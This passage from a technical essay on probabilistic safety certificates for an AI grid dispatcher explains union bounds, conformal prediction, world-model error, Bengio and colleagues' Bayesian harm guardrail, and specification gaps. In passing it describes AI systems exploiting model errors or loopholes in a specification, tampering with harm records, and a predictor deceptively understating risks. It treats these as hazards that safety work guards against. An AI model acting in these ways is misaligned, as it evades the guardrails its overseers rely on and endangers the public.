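With *n* terms, overlap can make the sum up to *n* times too high. This hardly matters for four error sources, but the dispatcher makes 105,120 decisions a year, and each adds a term. If the engineers can show only that each decision goes wrong with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the sum for the year is 1.05, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. More frequent decisions make the problem worse. If the AI acted every minute instead of every five, a line that stays dangerously hot for an hour would count 60 times instead of 12, although the grid would be no more dangerous.

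Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured this effect for a simulated robot driving among obstacles. They planned 100 paths through random environments, estimated each path's collision probability from 100,000 simulated runs, and compared the result with several bounds:

| Method | Probabilities needed | Mean absolute error | Average time |
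|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Each step | 40.59% | 0.01 s |
| Hunter–Worsley, successive steps only | Each step and each successive pair | 10.25% | 0.18 s |
| Hunter–Worsley, best set of lines | Each step and every pair | 8.63% | 2.41 s |
| Simulation | None | Reference | 46.83 s |

Most of the improvement comes from accounting for the overlap between each step and the next. A robot that is inside an obstacle at one moment is probably still inside it a moment later, and subtracting the joint probability removes the double counting. When Patil and Tanaka divided the same journey into shorter steps, the plain sum quickly rose to 1, while the sum corrected for successive pairs worsened much more slowly. They could calculate the pair probabilities because they assumed linear motion and normally distributed disturbances, assumptions that do not hold for a power grid.

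Assuming that the steps are independent does not replace these corrections, and Patil and Tanaka point out that it can also underestimate the risk. For example, if a robot can hit either of two obstacles but never both, the true probability of a collision is the full sum of the two probabilities, and the formula for independent events gives a lower figure.

A planner that relies on an overcautious bound may reject every route, including safe ones. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) reports that such bounds hinder overtaking in autonomous racing, though they suit slower settings with pedestrians.

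The same problem arises when engineers add up the risks of whole scenarios. Watson and colleagues divide a journey into scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light or one right turn on a race track. They look for a condition on the vehicle's state that holds at the start of each scenario and, if no accident happens, at its end. With such a condition, if each scenario has an accident probability of at most ε, any sequence of *k* scenarios has an accident probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound has the same form as the per-step bound of Dalrymple and colleagues and is slightly tighter than the sum *k*ε.

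For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and darkness, the researchers could prove the rule with ε = 0.306. After four scenarios, the rule gives 0.77, while the plain sum exceeds 1. After ten, the rule gives 0.97, which is hardly more useful than the plain sum. The researchers plotted such limits against the true worst-case error over all sequences of scenarios, and they describe the rule as sound but not tight.

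Their second test case, a simulated F1Tenth model race car, allows a comparison with exact figures. On tracks without left turns, ε is 0.13, so the limit for four segments is 0.43. The exact worst-case error probability for four right turns is 0.069 if the car has at least a 90% probability of starting in the middle of the track and facing forwards, so the limit is about six times too high. When left turns are possible, ε rises to 0.74 and the limit for four segments to 0.995. Under the same starting condition, the highest error probability among the five sequences that the researchers calculated exactly is 0.514.

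The gap arises because the rule allows for every segment starting in the worst state that the condition permits. The exact calculation follows the car's actual distribution of states from one segment to the next, but it requires knowing the sequence of segments in advance. Watson and colleagues warn that their error probabilities come from simplified models, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. There is no gap on straight segments with suitable starting states, because they proved that ε is zero for each such segment, which makes the sum zero too.

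### Bounding a whole trajectory at once

Engineers can avoid adding up the risk at each step if they treat a whole trajectory as one event. For example, a temperature stays below its limit all day exactly when its highest value that day is below the limit. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) states more generally that a constraint on the maximum of several quantities is equivalent to a joint constraint on all of them, whereas separate constraints whose failure probabilities add up to the permitted total tend to be quite conservative.

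*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this saves. In conformal prediction, engineers record a predictor's errors on a set of test cases and choose a margin just wide enough to cover, say, 95% of them. The next error then stays within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new case comes from the same source as the test cases.

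The researchers predicted where simulated pedestrians would walk over the next 20 time steps and wanted the whole path to stay within the margins with 95% probability. The older method divides the permitted 5% equally, so each step gets a margin meant to hold with 99.75% probability. In 100 trials, an average of 99.45% of paths stayed within all 20 margins, so the failure rate was 0.55%, about a ninth of the permitted rate. For the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the failure rate was 0.7%, about a seventh of the permitted rate.

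Their own method gives each path a single score, the largest of its weighted step errors. Later steps generally get smaller weights because predictions get worse with time. One margin for this score covers the whole path. Coverage was 95.6% for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the jet, close to the target, and the margins were smaller.

This method requires complete trajectories drawn independently from the same source, some of which must be set aside to choose the weights. To guarantee a failure probability of δ, conformal prediction needs at least (1 − δ)/δ test cases, which is only 19 for a 5% failure probability. With a year as one trajectory, the grid operator would need 2,499 independent years of records to support the world-model share of 0.0004. A separate margin for each five-minute step would require about 263 million years. Treating the year as a whole removes the repeated counting,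 but a guarantee about very rare errors still takes far more data than any grid can supply.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) divides a system's possible states into regions and finds an error margin for each. A racing car's estimate of its position, for example, may be good on a straight and poor near a corner, regardless of when the car gets there. The study then adds the permitted failure probabilities of at most nine regions instead of 50 time steps. A verification tool uses the margins to compute all the states that the system could reach, with 95% confidence overall.

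Geng and colleagues criticise adding a bound per time step, but their experiments compare their method with a stronger one, the whole-trajectory method of Cleaveland and colleagues. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, their reachable sets had a total width of 4.360 with seven regions, against 5.508 for the best Cleaveland result, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. For a simulated racing car, the total areas were almost the same, 2.456 and 2.469 square metres.

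In the racing experiment, between 96.6% and 97.7% of test runs stayed within the error margins, more than the 95% the researchers had asked for. They suspect the excess caution came from the union bound, which adds the failure probabilities of the regions. In Mountain Car, coverage was between 94.7% and 96.1%, although the method added over as many as seven regions, so failures in different regions can hardly have overlapped. The number of terms limits how far the sum can overstate the risk, but the actual overstatement depends on how often the failures coincide.

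### When the sum is too low

The sum an operator calculates can understate the risk. The union bound always holds for the true probabilities of all the events, but the operator adds estimates, which may be too low, for a list of events that may be incomplete.

When Watson and colleagues pooled TaxiNet's bright and dark images, as earlier work had done, they got a worst-case error probability of 0.307 over 40 steps. For 40 steps in darkness, it was 0.551. A safety case that used the pooled figure for a plane taxiing at night would understate the worst-case probability by almost half, and adding further terms correctly would not fix the underestimate.

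With ε = 0.306, the rule gives a limit of 0.52 for two dark scenarios. This limit applies only to starts from which a single dark scenario causes an error with a probability of at most 0.306. Some starts that are on the centreline with 90% probability fail this condition, and the exact worst case is 0.551. An engineer who overlooked the condition would report a limit that the system exceeds.

A sum over time steps can also be too low, because a robot may clip a corner between two of the moments at which engineers calculate its collision risk. More frequent checks narrow these gaps, but they also push the plain sum towards 1, which can make it useless. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) presents a method for steering systems under random disturbances. The method splits its joint safety constraints with the union bound but enforces them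 only at selected moments. According to the paper, the constraints can be enforced in continuous time, but the paper leaves this out.

On the grid, the five terms cover every route to harm by definition, so an omission will usually be hidden inside one of them. The engineers might get 0.0004 for the world model by adding up their error estimates for 200 line ratings, but forget the transformers. If the errors are independent and the other figures are exact, the sum of the four error terms exceeds the true probability by only 0.00000027, so a forgotten fault with a probability of 1 in 3 million per year would make the total too low. Larger mistakes can outweigh any overlap between the errors. If the probability that deployment shift causes a harmful blackout is 0.003 per year instead of 0.0003, the grid's true risk is at least 0.003 by the lower Fréchet limit, which is three times the harm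 bound.

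## Errors in the world model

World-model error has the largest share of the grid's error budget, 0.0004 per year. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, the chance of a model error at each of the year's 105,120 decisions, ε, can be at most about 3.8 in a billion.

### What the per-step figure assumes

ε limits the chance of an error given no earlier one. It must also hold in the situations that the AI brings about, which may be rare in the engineers' data. Suppose the engineers validated the model for every load up to a line's full rating, but human dispatchers seldom went above 80%. If the model is accurate up to 80% but understates the line's temperature at 95%, a test against past records would find almost no errors. The AI, looking for the cheapest schedule that is safe according to the model, would then load the line to 95%.

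*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, describes the general problem that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1,000 schedules have the same true safety margin, and the model's estimates of those margins have independent, normally distributed errors. The schedule with the best estimate will on average look safer than it is by 3.2 standard deviations of the error. An error rate measured on randomly chosen schedules is therefore a poor guide to the error on the one the AI picks. A safe choice of ε has to cover every state the AI could reach and every action it could take there.

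The formula also assumes that each step brings a new chance of error. That suits a faulty meter reading, but many modelling mistakes concern fixed facts. Suppose the engineers put a probability of 0.0004 on their cooling formula being wrong for still air. Entering this as ε would give the dispatcher almost no chance of getting through the year, since 0.9996 to the power of 105,120 is close to zero. But the cooling formula is either right at every step or wrong at every step, so the doubt takes up only 0.0004 of the share in total. Before dividing the share by the number of decisions, the operator has to separate doubts about fixed facts from errors that can arise anew every five minutes.

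### What observation can establish

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when no failure has occurred. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is therefore an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence.

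To support 0.0004 per year, the operator would need 3/0.0004, or 7,500 years, without a harmful blackout caused by a model error. Counting decisions instead of years doesn't shorten this, because an ε of 3.8 in a billion requires about 788 million decisions without an error, which also takes 7,500 years. That figure is optimistic, because successive decisions aren't independent. A mild July contains 8,928 of them, nearly all made in similar weather. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 11,900 years.

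Even with data pooled from a hundred similar grids, collecting the evidence would take 75 years, which is still far too long. The operator therefore can't justify the world model's share of the error budget by observing harm directly, and needs evidence about the model's parts and an argument that connects that evidence to the whole year of operation.

### From one step to a whole year

The total variation distance between two distributions gives "wrong with probability ε" an exact meaning. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a distance of δ of the real one. Mathematicians can then imagine the model and the real grid running side by side with linked random draws. Whenever both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They stay together for all *n* steps with a probability of at least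 (1 − δ)ⁿ, and as long as they do, a forbidden outcome on the real grid is also a forbidden outcome in the model. Therefore

P(forbidden outcome on the grid) ≤ P(forbidden outcome in the model) + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ,

and the last two terms together are at most *n*δ. This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. It holds for any policy, including one that exploits the model's mistakes, because δ covers every state and action. Without further knowledge, nobody can improve on it. If the model treats a line as perfectly safe and the real line fails with probability δ at every step, the error over the year is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

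The lemma turns a claim about a whole grid over a whole year into claims about single steps, which engineers can support with physics and component tests. For example, a laboratory can heat a conductor in still air hundreds of times without waiting for windless afternoons. The lemma doesn't make a tiny δ easier to measure, because an event with a probability of 3.8 in a billion would probably never appear in the records.

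Total variation distance is too strict, though, for quantities such as temperature. If the model predicts exactly 80.0 °C and the line is at exactly 80.1 °C, the distance between prediction and reality is 1, the maximum, although a tenth of a degree hurts nobody. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate dealt with this problem through approximate simulation relations, which connect a detailed system to a simpler model, called an abstraction, with two tolerances. One is a permitted gap η between the outputs of the two systems. The other is a probability δ, at each step, that the gap grows beyond η. If the line must stay below 90 °C, the verifier checks that the abstraction stays below 90 − η, and

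P(line exceeds 90 °C) ≤ P(abstraction exceeds 90 − η) + *n*δ.

The temperature gap must not build up from step to step. Suppose that any gap shrinks by a third in each five-minute step, because a hotter line loses heat faster, and that the abstraction's error adds at most 1 °C per step. A gap of 3 °C then becomes at most 2 + 1 = 3 °C, so η = 3 °C works as long as the error stays within 1 °C per step. The verifier has to prove that the abstraction's temperature stays within 87 °C instead of 90 °C, but the operator can then ignore errors of up to 1 °C per step.

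The remaining term is δ, the probability of an error above 1 °C. If the errors followed a normal distribution, δ would be 3.8 in a billion only if 1 °C were about 5.9 standard deviations. No data set a grid operator could collect would confirm the shape of the distribution that far out, and real errors often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. A physical argument that the error cannot exceed 1 °C would support such a small δ better than a fitted curve would.

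A sound abstraction avoids δ because it includes every behaviour of the detailed system. Dalrymple and colleagues would like world models that engineers have formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They expect this to require immense computing power and suggest building the models from modules, as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. However, simulation relations and sound abstractions normally compare one mathematical description with another. They can account for the error introduced by simplifying a detailed grid model, but any difference between that model and the real grid needs separate evidence.

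### Putting the doubt inside the model

Engineers who are unsure of a line's cooling rate can give the verifier an interval instead of a single value. The certificate then has to hold for every value in the interval, and the line contributes to world-model error only if its true cooling rate falls outside it. Widening the interval shifts uncertainty from the world-model term to the certified residual. If this raises the residual from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and lowers world-model error from 0.0004 to 0.0002, the total falls by 0.0001, although the certificate looks worse.

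Statistics can make this kind of doubt very small with a reasonable amount of work. If the 0.0004 has to cover 200 independently measured line ratings, each interval can have at most a 2 in a million chance of missing the true value. With normally distributed measurement errors, such an interval is about 2.4 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval from the same data. Engineers can get back to the ordinary width by taking about six times as many measurements, which adds a few weeks of work. But the calculation covers only random errors. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, further readings make the interval narrower around the wrong value.

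Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied the idea to a self-driving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only when a neural network detects the obstacle in the car's camera image. Nobody can write equations for what the network will detect, so the researchers estimated its detection probabilities from data and put them into an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition between states has a range of possible probabilities.

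To build it, they divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the average detection probability in each bin. They then widened each interval, because detection may be easier at the near end of a bin than at the far end. To estimate how much to widen each interval, they fitted a smooth curve to all the data and measured how much it rose or fell within the bin.

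The confidence intervals split one allowance for error equally. With 42 bins of 5 metres and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.88% confidence, which makes it only about 65% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The number of bins matters more through its effect on bin width. Narrow bins contain fewer images, which makes their intervals wider, while the intervals for broad bins need more widening to allow for the change in detection probability within each bin.

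In a driving simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 detection results from 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. They then tested the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The limits from their model contained this whole range at every bin width they tried. Without the final widening, the limits were correct only for small bins. The limits from an older method, which used plain averages instead of confidence intervals, never contained the true figure.

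The guarantee assumes, without proof, that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The researchers say that this largely held in their tests, and in a separate experiment with a known detection curve, 70% of the widening was enough. The confidence intervals also treat images as independent, but successive images from one drive look much alike, so the 181,000 results may contain far less information than 181,000 independent ones would. Finally, the tested system crashes two times out of three, and 500 runs are plenty to check a limit near 66% but too few to check a limit of 4 in 10,000.

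### A cautious theory that fits the evidence

An interval helps when engineers know which quantity they are unsure about. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers broader uncertainty between rival theories of how the world works. The goal is a guardrail that checks every action before it is taken and blocks it if its probability of harm could be too high.

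The guardrail has a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). As data *D* arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability the theory assigned to the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior probability P(τ | *D*). One theory on the list, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which. The guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability of harm under τ*.

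Averaging over the theories can give too low a figure if the true theory is in a minority. Using the most pessimistic theory on the list is safe, but then one absurd theory can block every action. Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible. For a proposed action *x*, they choose the theory with the largest product

P(τ | *D*) × P(harm | *x*, τ, *D*)

and use that theory's probability of harm.

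When the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, they prove that after enough data this figure is never below the true one. As data accumulates, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 and eventually exceeds that of every other theory. From then on, a rival that predicts a lower probability of harm than the true theory also has a lower posterior, so it cannot have the largest product of the two. The chosen theory is therefore either the true one or one that predicts at least as high a probability of harm.

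The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough, but it doesn't give the amount, and with less data the reported risk can be badly wrong. Suppose the old substation hasn't been inspected and there is a 1% chance that its relay settings don't match the manual. Multiplying each theory's probability by its risk of harm gives 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 for matching settings and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a mismatch. The mismatch theory has the slightly larger product, so the guardrail picks it and reports a risk of 1 in 100. If slightly better evidence lowers the probability of a mismatch to 0.9%, the guardrail picks the other theory and the reported risk drops to 1 in 10,000. If the settings are in fact wrong, the guardrail now understates the risk a hundredfold.

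### Evidence that arrives in any order

Grid data are not independent draws from one source, because today's weather and dispatch affect tomorrow's readings. For such data, Bengio and colleagues have a different result, which gives a numerical bound. They consider the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1/P(τ* | *D*). If the data come from τ*, this quantity does not increase on average from one observation to the next. They compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. Such a price has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise buying the share and waiting for the rise would be profitable on average. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

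The guardrail can therefore discard very improbable theories with little risk of discarding the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

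Suppose the operator allocates half of its world-model share to this doubt, so δ is 0.0002, and the mismatch theory has a prior of 1%. Then α must be below 2 in a million, and the guardrail must account for the mismatch until the theory's posterior falls to about that level. To get it that low, the operator needs an inspection that would wrongly report matching settings in at most about 1 in 5,000 mismatched substations.

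Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker limit that doesn't require a search for this set. It is the largest product of posterior and harm over all theories, divided by δP(τ*). In the example, this is 0.0001 × 500,000 = 50, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Because the stronger result covers all times at once, the operator counts δ only once, however many decisions the AI makes, which is an advantage over the (1 − ε)ⁿ argument. The risk from each permitted action still adds up, however. If the guardrail allows only actions whose highest probability of harm is at most *C*, the probability of harm over *n* actions is at most δ + *nC*. To keep *nC* at 0.0001 over a year, the dispatcher's *C* would have to be about 1 in a billion.

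### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated row of ten slot machines. Each machine has or lacks each of ten features. A hidden pattern, drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities, determines which features pay, and a machine's average payout is the number of paying features it has. Individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. An agent plays up to 25 times per episode and learns about the pattern from its payouts. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and setting.

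A guardrail given the hidden pattern kept explosions close to zero when *C* was small. At *C* = 0.1, even this guardrail allowed many explosions; a 10% risk on each of 25 plays adds up to a 93% risk per episode. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no explosions at small *C* and frequent ones at larger *C*.

The performance of the guardrail based on the set of plausible theories depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every play, so explosions were rare and rewards low; when α was close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions this experiment breaks, was about as cautious as the set-based guardrail with a low α.

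The true pattern has a prior of only 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. At larger values of α, the limit held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous plays. For plays with a true explosion probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large. A grid operator who checked a guardrail over all 105,120 decisions in a year could miss the same problem, since only a handful of them may be dangerous.

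Overcaution would also be a bigger problem on the grid. In the experiment, an episode ended when the guardrail had blocked every machine. A grid has to keep running, so the backup controller would have to take over.

Data can't reveal one kind of error in time. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the *records* will show harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the set of plausible theories will very probably contain both until the first recording failure. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

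### When the true theory is not on the list

All these results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if it doesn't, the posterior for independent data settles on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well a theory predicts the data. This gives the grid little protection, because nearly all the data come from ordinary days, and a theory can predict those very well while being wrong about a heavily loaded line in still air.

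*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft on an internet forum, objects that requiring the list to contain a correct theory makes the guarantee circular. Confirming that the list contains one would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The objection is right that Bayesian updating cannot establish this condition. But including a correct theory somewhere in a long list is easier than identifying it, so the objection goes too far in equating the two tasks.

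A longer list generally leaves each theory with a smaller prior, however, because the priors must add up to 1. Bayesian proposals often give simpler theories more weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. In a common version of this rule, each additional bit of description halves the prior. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, about as much as 125 letters of text, then has a prior of roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. With δ at 0.0002, α would be a decimal point followed by more than 300 zeros. The guardrail could hardly ever discard a theory, so it would block practically everything. A universal list therefore meets the condition but gives no useful limit. The operator would do better with a short list based on established physics, in which the theories differ only on open questions, but would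 then have to estimate the probability that the list is incomplete.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is part of the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build a system that predicts without having goals. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that the approach might improve as AI grows more powerful, because neural networks with more computing power can come closer to the exact posterior, even with limited data. But more computing power does not bring the posterior closer to the truth. If the data contain no windless afternoons at high load, even an exact posterior will keep the prior's uncertainty or error about them.

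The programme's most recent safety argument confirms this limit. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that training produces a predictor that causes harm by understating risks in a coordinated way. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among all those that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. The second is how much training can increase that fraction. They argue that both are small because large-scale deception needs many matching errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

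This addresses a serious worry about any learned guardrail, but it does not change the grid's 0.0004. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior, not the real world. They again assume that the class of theories contains a correct one, because language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. They call it a "separate, credible question" whether finite data are enough to recognise the relevant dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the research, likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes, which would include a world-model error about a sagging line.

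A learned predictor would also add its own errors. Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin at least as large as the gap between the predictor and the exact posterior. If the permitted risk is 1 in a billion per decision, the gap would have to be smaller than that, or the margin would use up the whole allowance.

### Whether the world is too complex to model

Some object that the world is too complex to model, partly because it contains chaotic systems such as the weather. A forecast error that doubles every day grows a billionfold in a month, so no simulation relation could keep a model of next month's wind close to the real wind.

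Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which is convincing for this kind of complexity. Nobody can forecast the wind on a given afternoon next July, but the certificate needs only a limit on how often it drops almost to nothing, which decades of records provide. They add that a model needs no more detail than the specification requires. To show that a line stays cool enough, the verifier needs an upper limit on the district's demand, not a record of individual households' use. If the uncertainty is too great, the verifier fails to certify the dispatcher, which disappoints the operator but doesn't endanger the public, provided the set of models is wide enough to contain the truth.

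The objection is stronger against what the model leaves out altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if no model is accurate enough to ensure a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. That is a fair defence against rival methods that claim the same guarantee, but the omissions are still just as dangerous. The operator can lessen the danger by reducing what the model has to get right. A relay that disconnects any line above 90 °C works whether or not the cooling formula is correct, although the model then has to cover what happens when several relays act at once.

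The answer may also differ from one part of a model to another. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded:

- Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which engineers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made.
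- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models formally verified as sound abstractions of physics.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can combine several levels. The rule that the AI never orders a power station to exceed its rated output could reach level 5, since it concerns only the AI's commands, not their effects. Line heating might one day reach level 4. The behaviour of customers and battery owners is unlikely to get beyond level 3, where the model gives sets of possible behaviours instead of predictions. Most of the budget for world-model error should therefore go to the weaker parts.

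Even a world model with perfect physics would depend on measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. For the grid, the laws of heat and gravity determine how far a line sags at a given temperature, but not the height of the tree underneath. Somebody has to measure the tree, and the chance that the measurement is wrong counts toward the 0.0004.

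## Harm that the specification permits

The grid's budget sets aside 0.00015 per year for the specification gap, which covers harm such as the ventilator patient's death during a 50-minute power cut that the specification permits.

Better measurements reduce world-model error, and a second verifier can reduce verifier unsoundness, but neither changes this term. Checking the proof doesn't help either, because the verifier works from the formula, not from what people meant by it. In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's test collection includes 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification for Dafny, a programming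 language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification.

A weaker specification can make the certificate look better. If the engineers raised the threshold for a forbidden blackout from 50,000 customers to 500,000, fewer outcomes would count as forbidden, and the certified residual might fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The grid would be no safer, because the specification would now permit blackouts between those two sizes and no proof would cover them.

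### How harm escapes the formula

A *missing hazard* is a danger that nobody thought of when writing the specification. For example, a chemical plant on the grid may need power for its cooling pumps. If it loses power for ten minutes, a vessel overheats and injures two workers, and no clause in the specification forbids this.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something harder to define. On the grid, the size and length of a blackout stand in for injury. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement of harm in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Large, long blackouts may have caused most injuries under human dispatchers, but the AI dispatcher looks for the cheapest schedule that the specification allows, and briefly cutting power to 40,000 customers may cost less than reserve power.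 Dalrymple and colleagues require the value of a specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and then has no reason to optimise it further. But the dispatcher also has to keep costs down, so it still has a reason to choose schedules that only just meet the specification.

A *mistranslation* occurs when people intend the right rule but write a formula that doesn't express it. Designers usually describe systems in fairly informal language, and *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) notes that errors can enter when designers or verifiers misunderstand these descriptions. For example, an engineer might apply the regulator's limit of 50,000 customers to each substation instead of the whole region. A two-hour blackout affecting 30,000 customers at each of three substations would then satisfy the formula but break the regulator's rule.

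People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose an elderly man falls on dark stairs during a power cut and breaks his hip. The regulator counts this as a serious injury caused by the AI, while the operator blames a missing handrail. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. Ammann adds that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and asks how the people affected can have a legitimate say in those choices.

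A yearly probability makes sense for only some of these problems. Deaths during permitted cuts and injuries at the chemical works both have a frequency, although nobody will look for the frequency of a hazard they haven't thought of. Past frequencies may also underestimate the risk from an AI that seeks out whatever the specification allows. A mistranslated formula is wrong every year, so only the harm it causes has a frequency. Engineers can still estimate the probability that the formula is wrong and multiply it by the yearly probability of harm if it is.

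A dispute over whether the broken hip counts has no probability of this kind, because no inspection could settle it. Until someone with authority decides, "probability of a harmful blackout" has two values. Suppose permitted cuts lead to a death with a probability of 0.0001 per year, and to either a death or a broken bone with a probability of 0.0005. The gap is within its share of 0.00015 if only deaths count, but is more than three times that share if broken bones count too.

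### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Each level leaves a different kind of gap:

| Level | Specification | Consequence for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | All harm falls into the gap |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions and preferences | The gap depends on what the judges notice |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets rules in ordinary language | The rules can be broad, but nobody can inspect how the AI reads them |
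| 3 | People write formulas for a few tractable properties | Mistranslations are fairly easy to find, but many hazards may be missing |
| 4 | Logical formulas use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | A network that recognises injury may be a better proxy than a customer count, but it may fail in unfamiliar cases |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and people audit all of them | More hazards can be included, but auditors may overlook mistranslations |
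| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties | Few hazards are missing, but there are many formulas to get right |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want in every context | There is no gap, provided people agree on what they want |

The grid's rule about 50,000 customers is at level 3. A higher-level rule would require the world model to cover more. For example, a clause protecting ventilator patients requires a model of where they live and how long their batteries last, and mistakes in that model count as world-model error.

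However, engineers don't need a formula for every component. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Likewise, the dispatcher's specification can refer to blackouts without defining a good demand forecast.

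### A causal definition of harm

A specification could define harm itself instead of counting customers. Dalrymple and colleagues outline such a definition in an appendix, using a causal model, which is a network of variables where equations determine each variable from those that directly influence it and outside factors determine the variables at the top. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an engineer changes one variable, leaves everything upstream unchanged and recalculates everything downstream. In simplified form, one event rather than another caused an outcome if the other event would have led to a different outcome.

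The definition of harm adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event *X* = *x* causes harm if it meets two conditions:

- The actual outcome *o* has a lower utility than the default.
- There is an alternative *x*′ such that *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ caused *o* rather than an outcome *o*′ with a higher utility.

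Suppose the dispatcher cuts off a district and a patient dies. This outcome has a utility of 0.2, below the default of 0.9. If the dispatcher had started an idle gas turbine instead, everyone would have kept power and the utility would have been 1, so the cut caused harm. If a storm had brought down the only line to the district, no decision by the dispatcher could have saved the patient, so the second condition would fail. The definition can therefore separate blackouts caused by the AI from those caused by storms, which a customer count alone cannot do.

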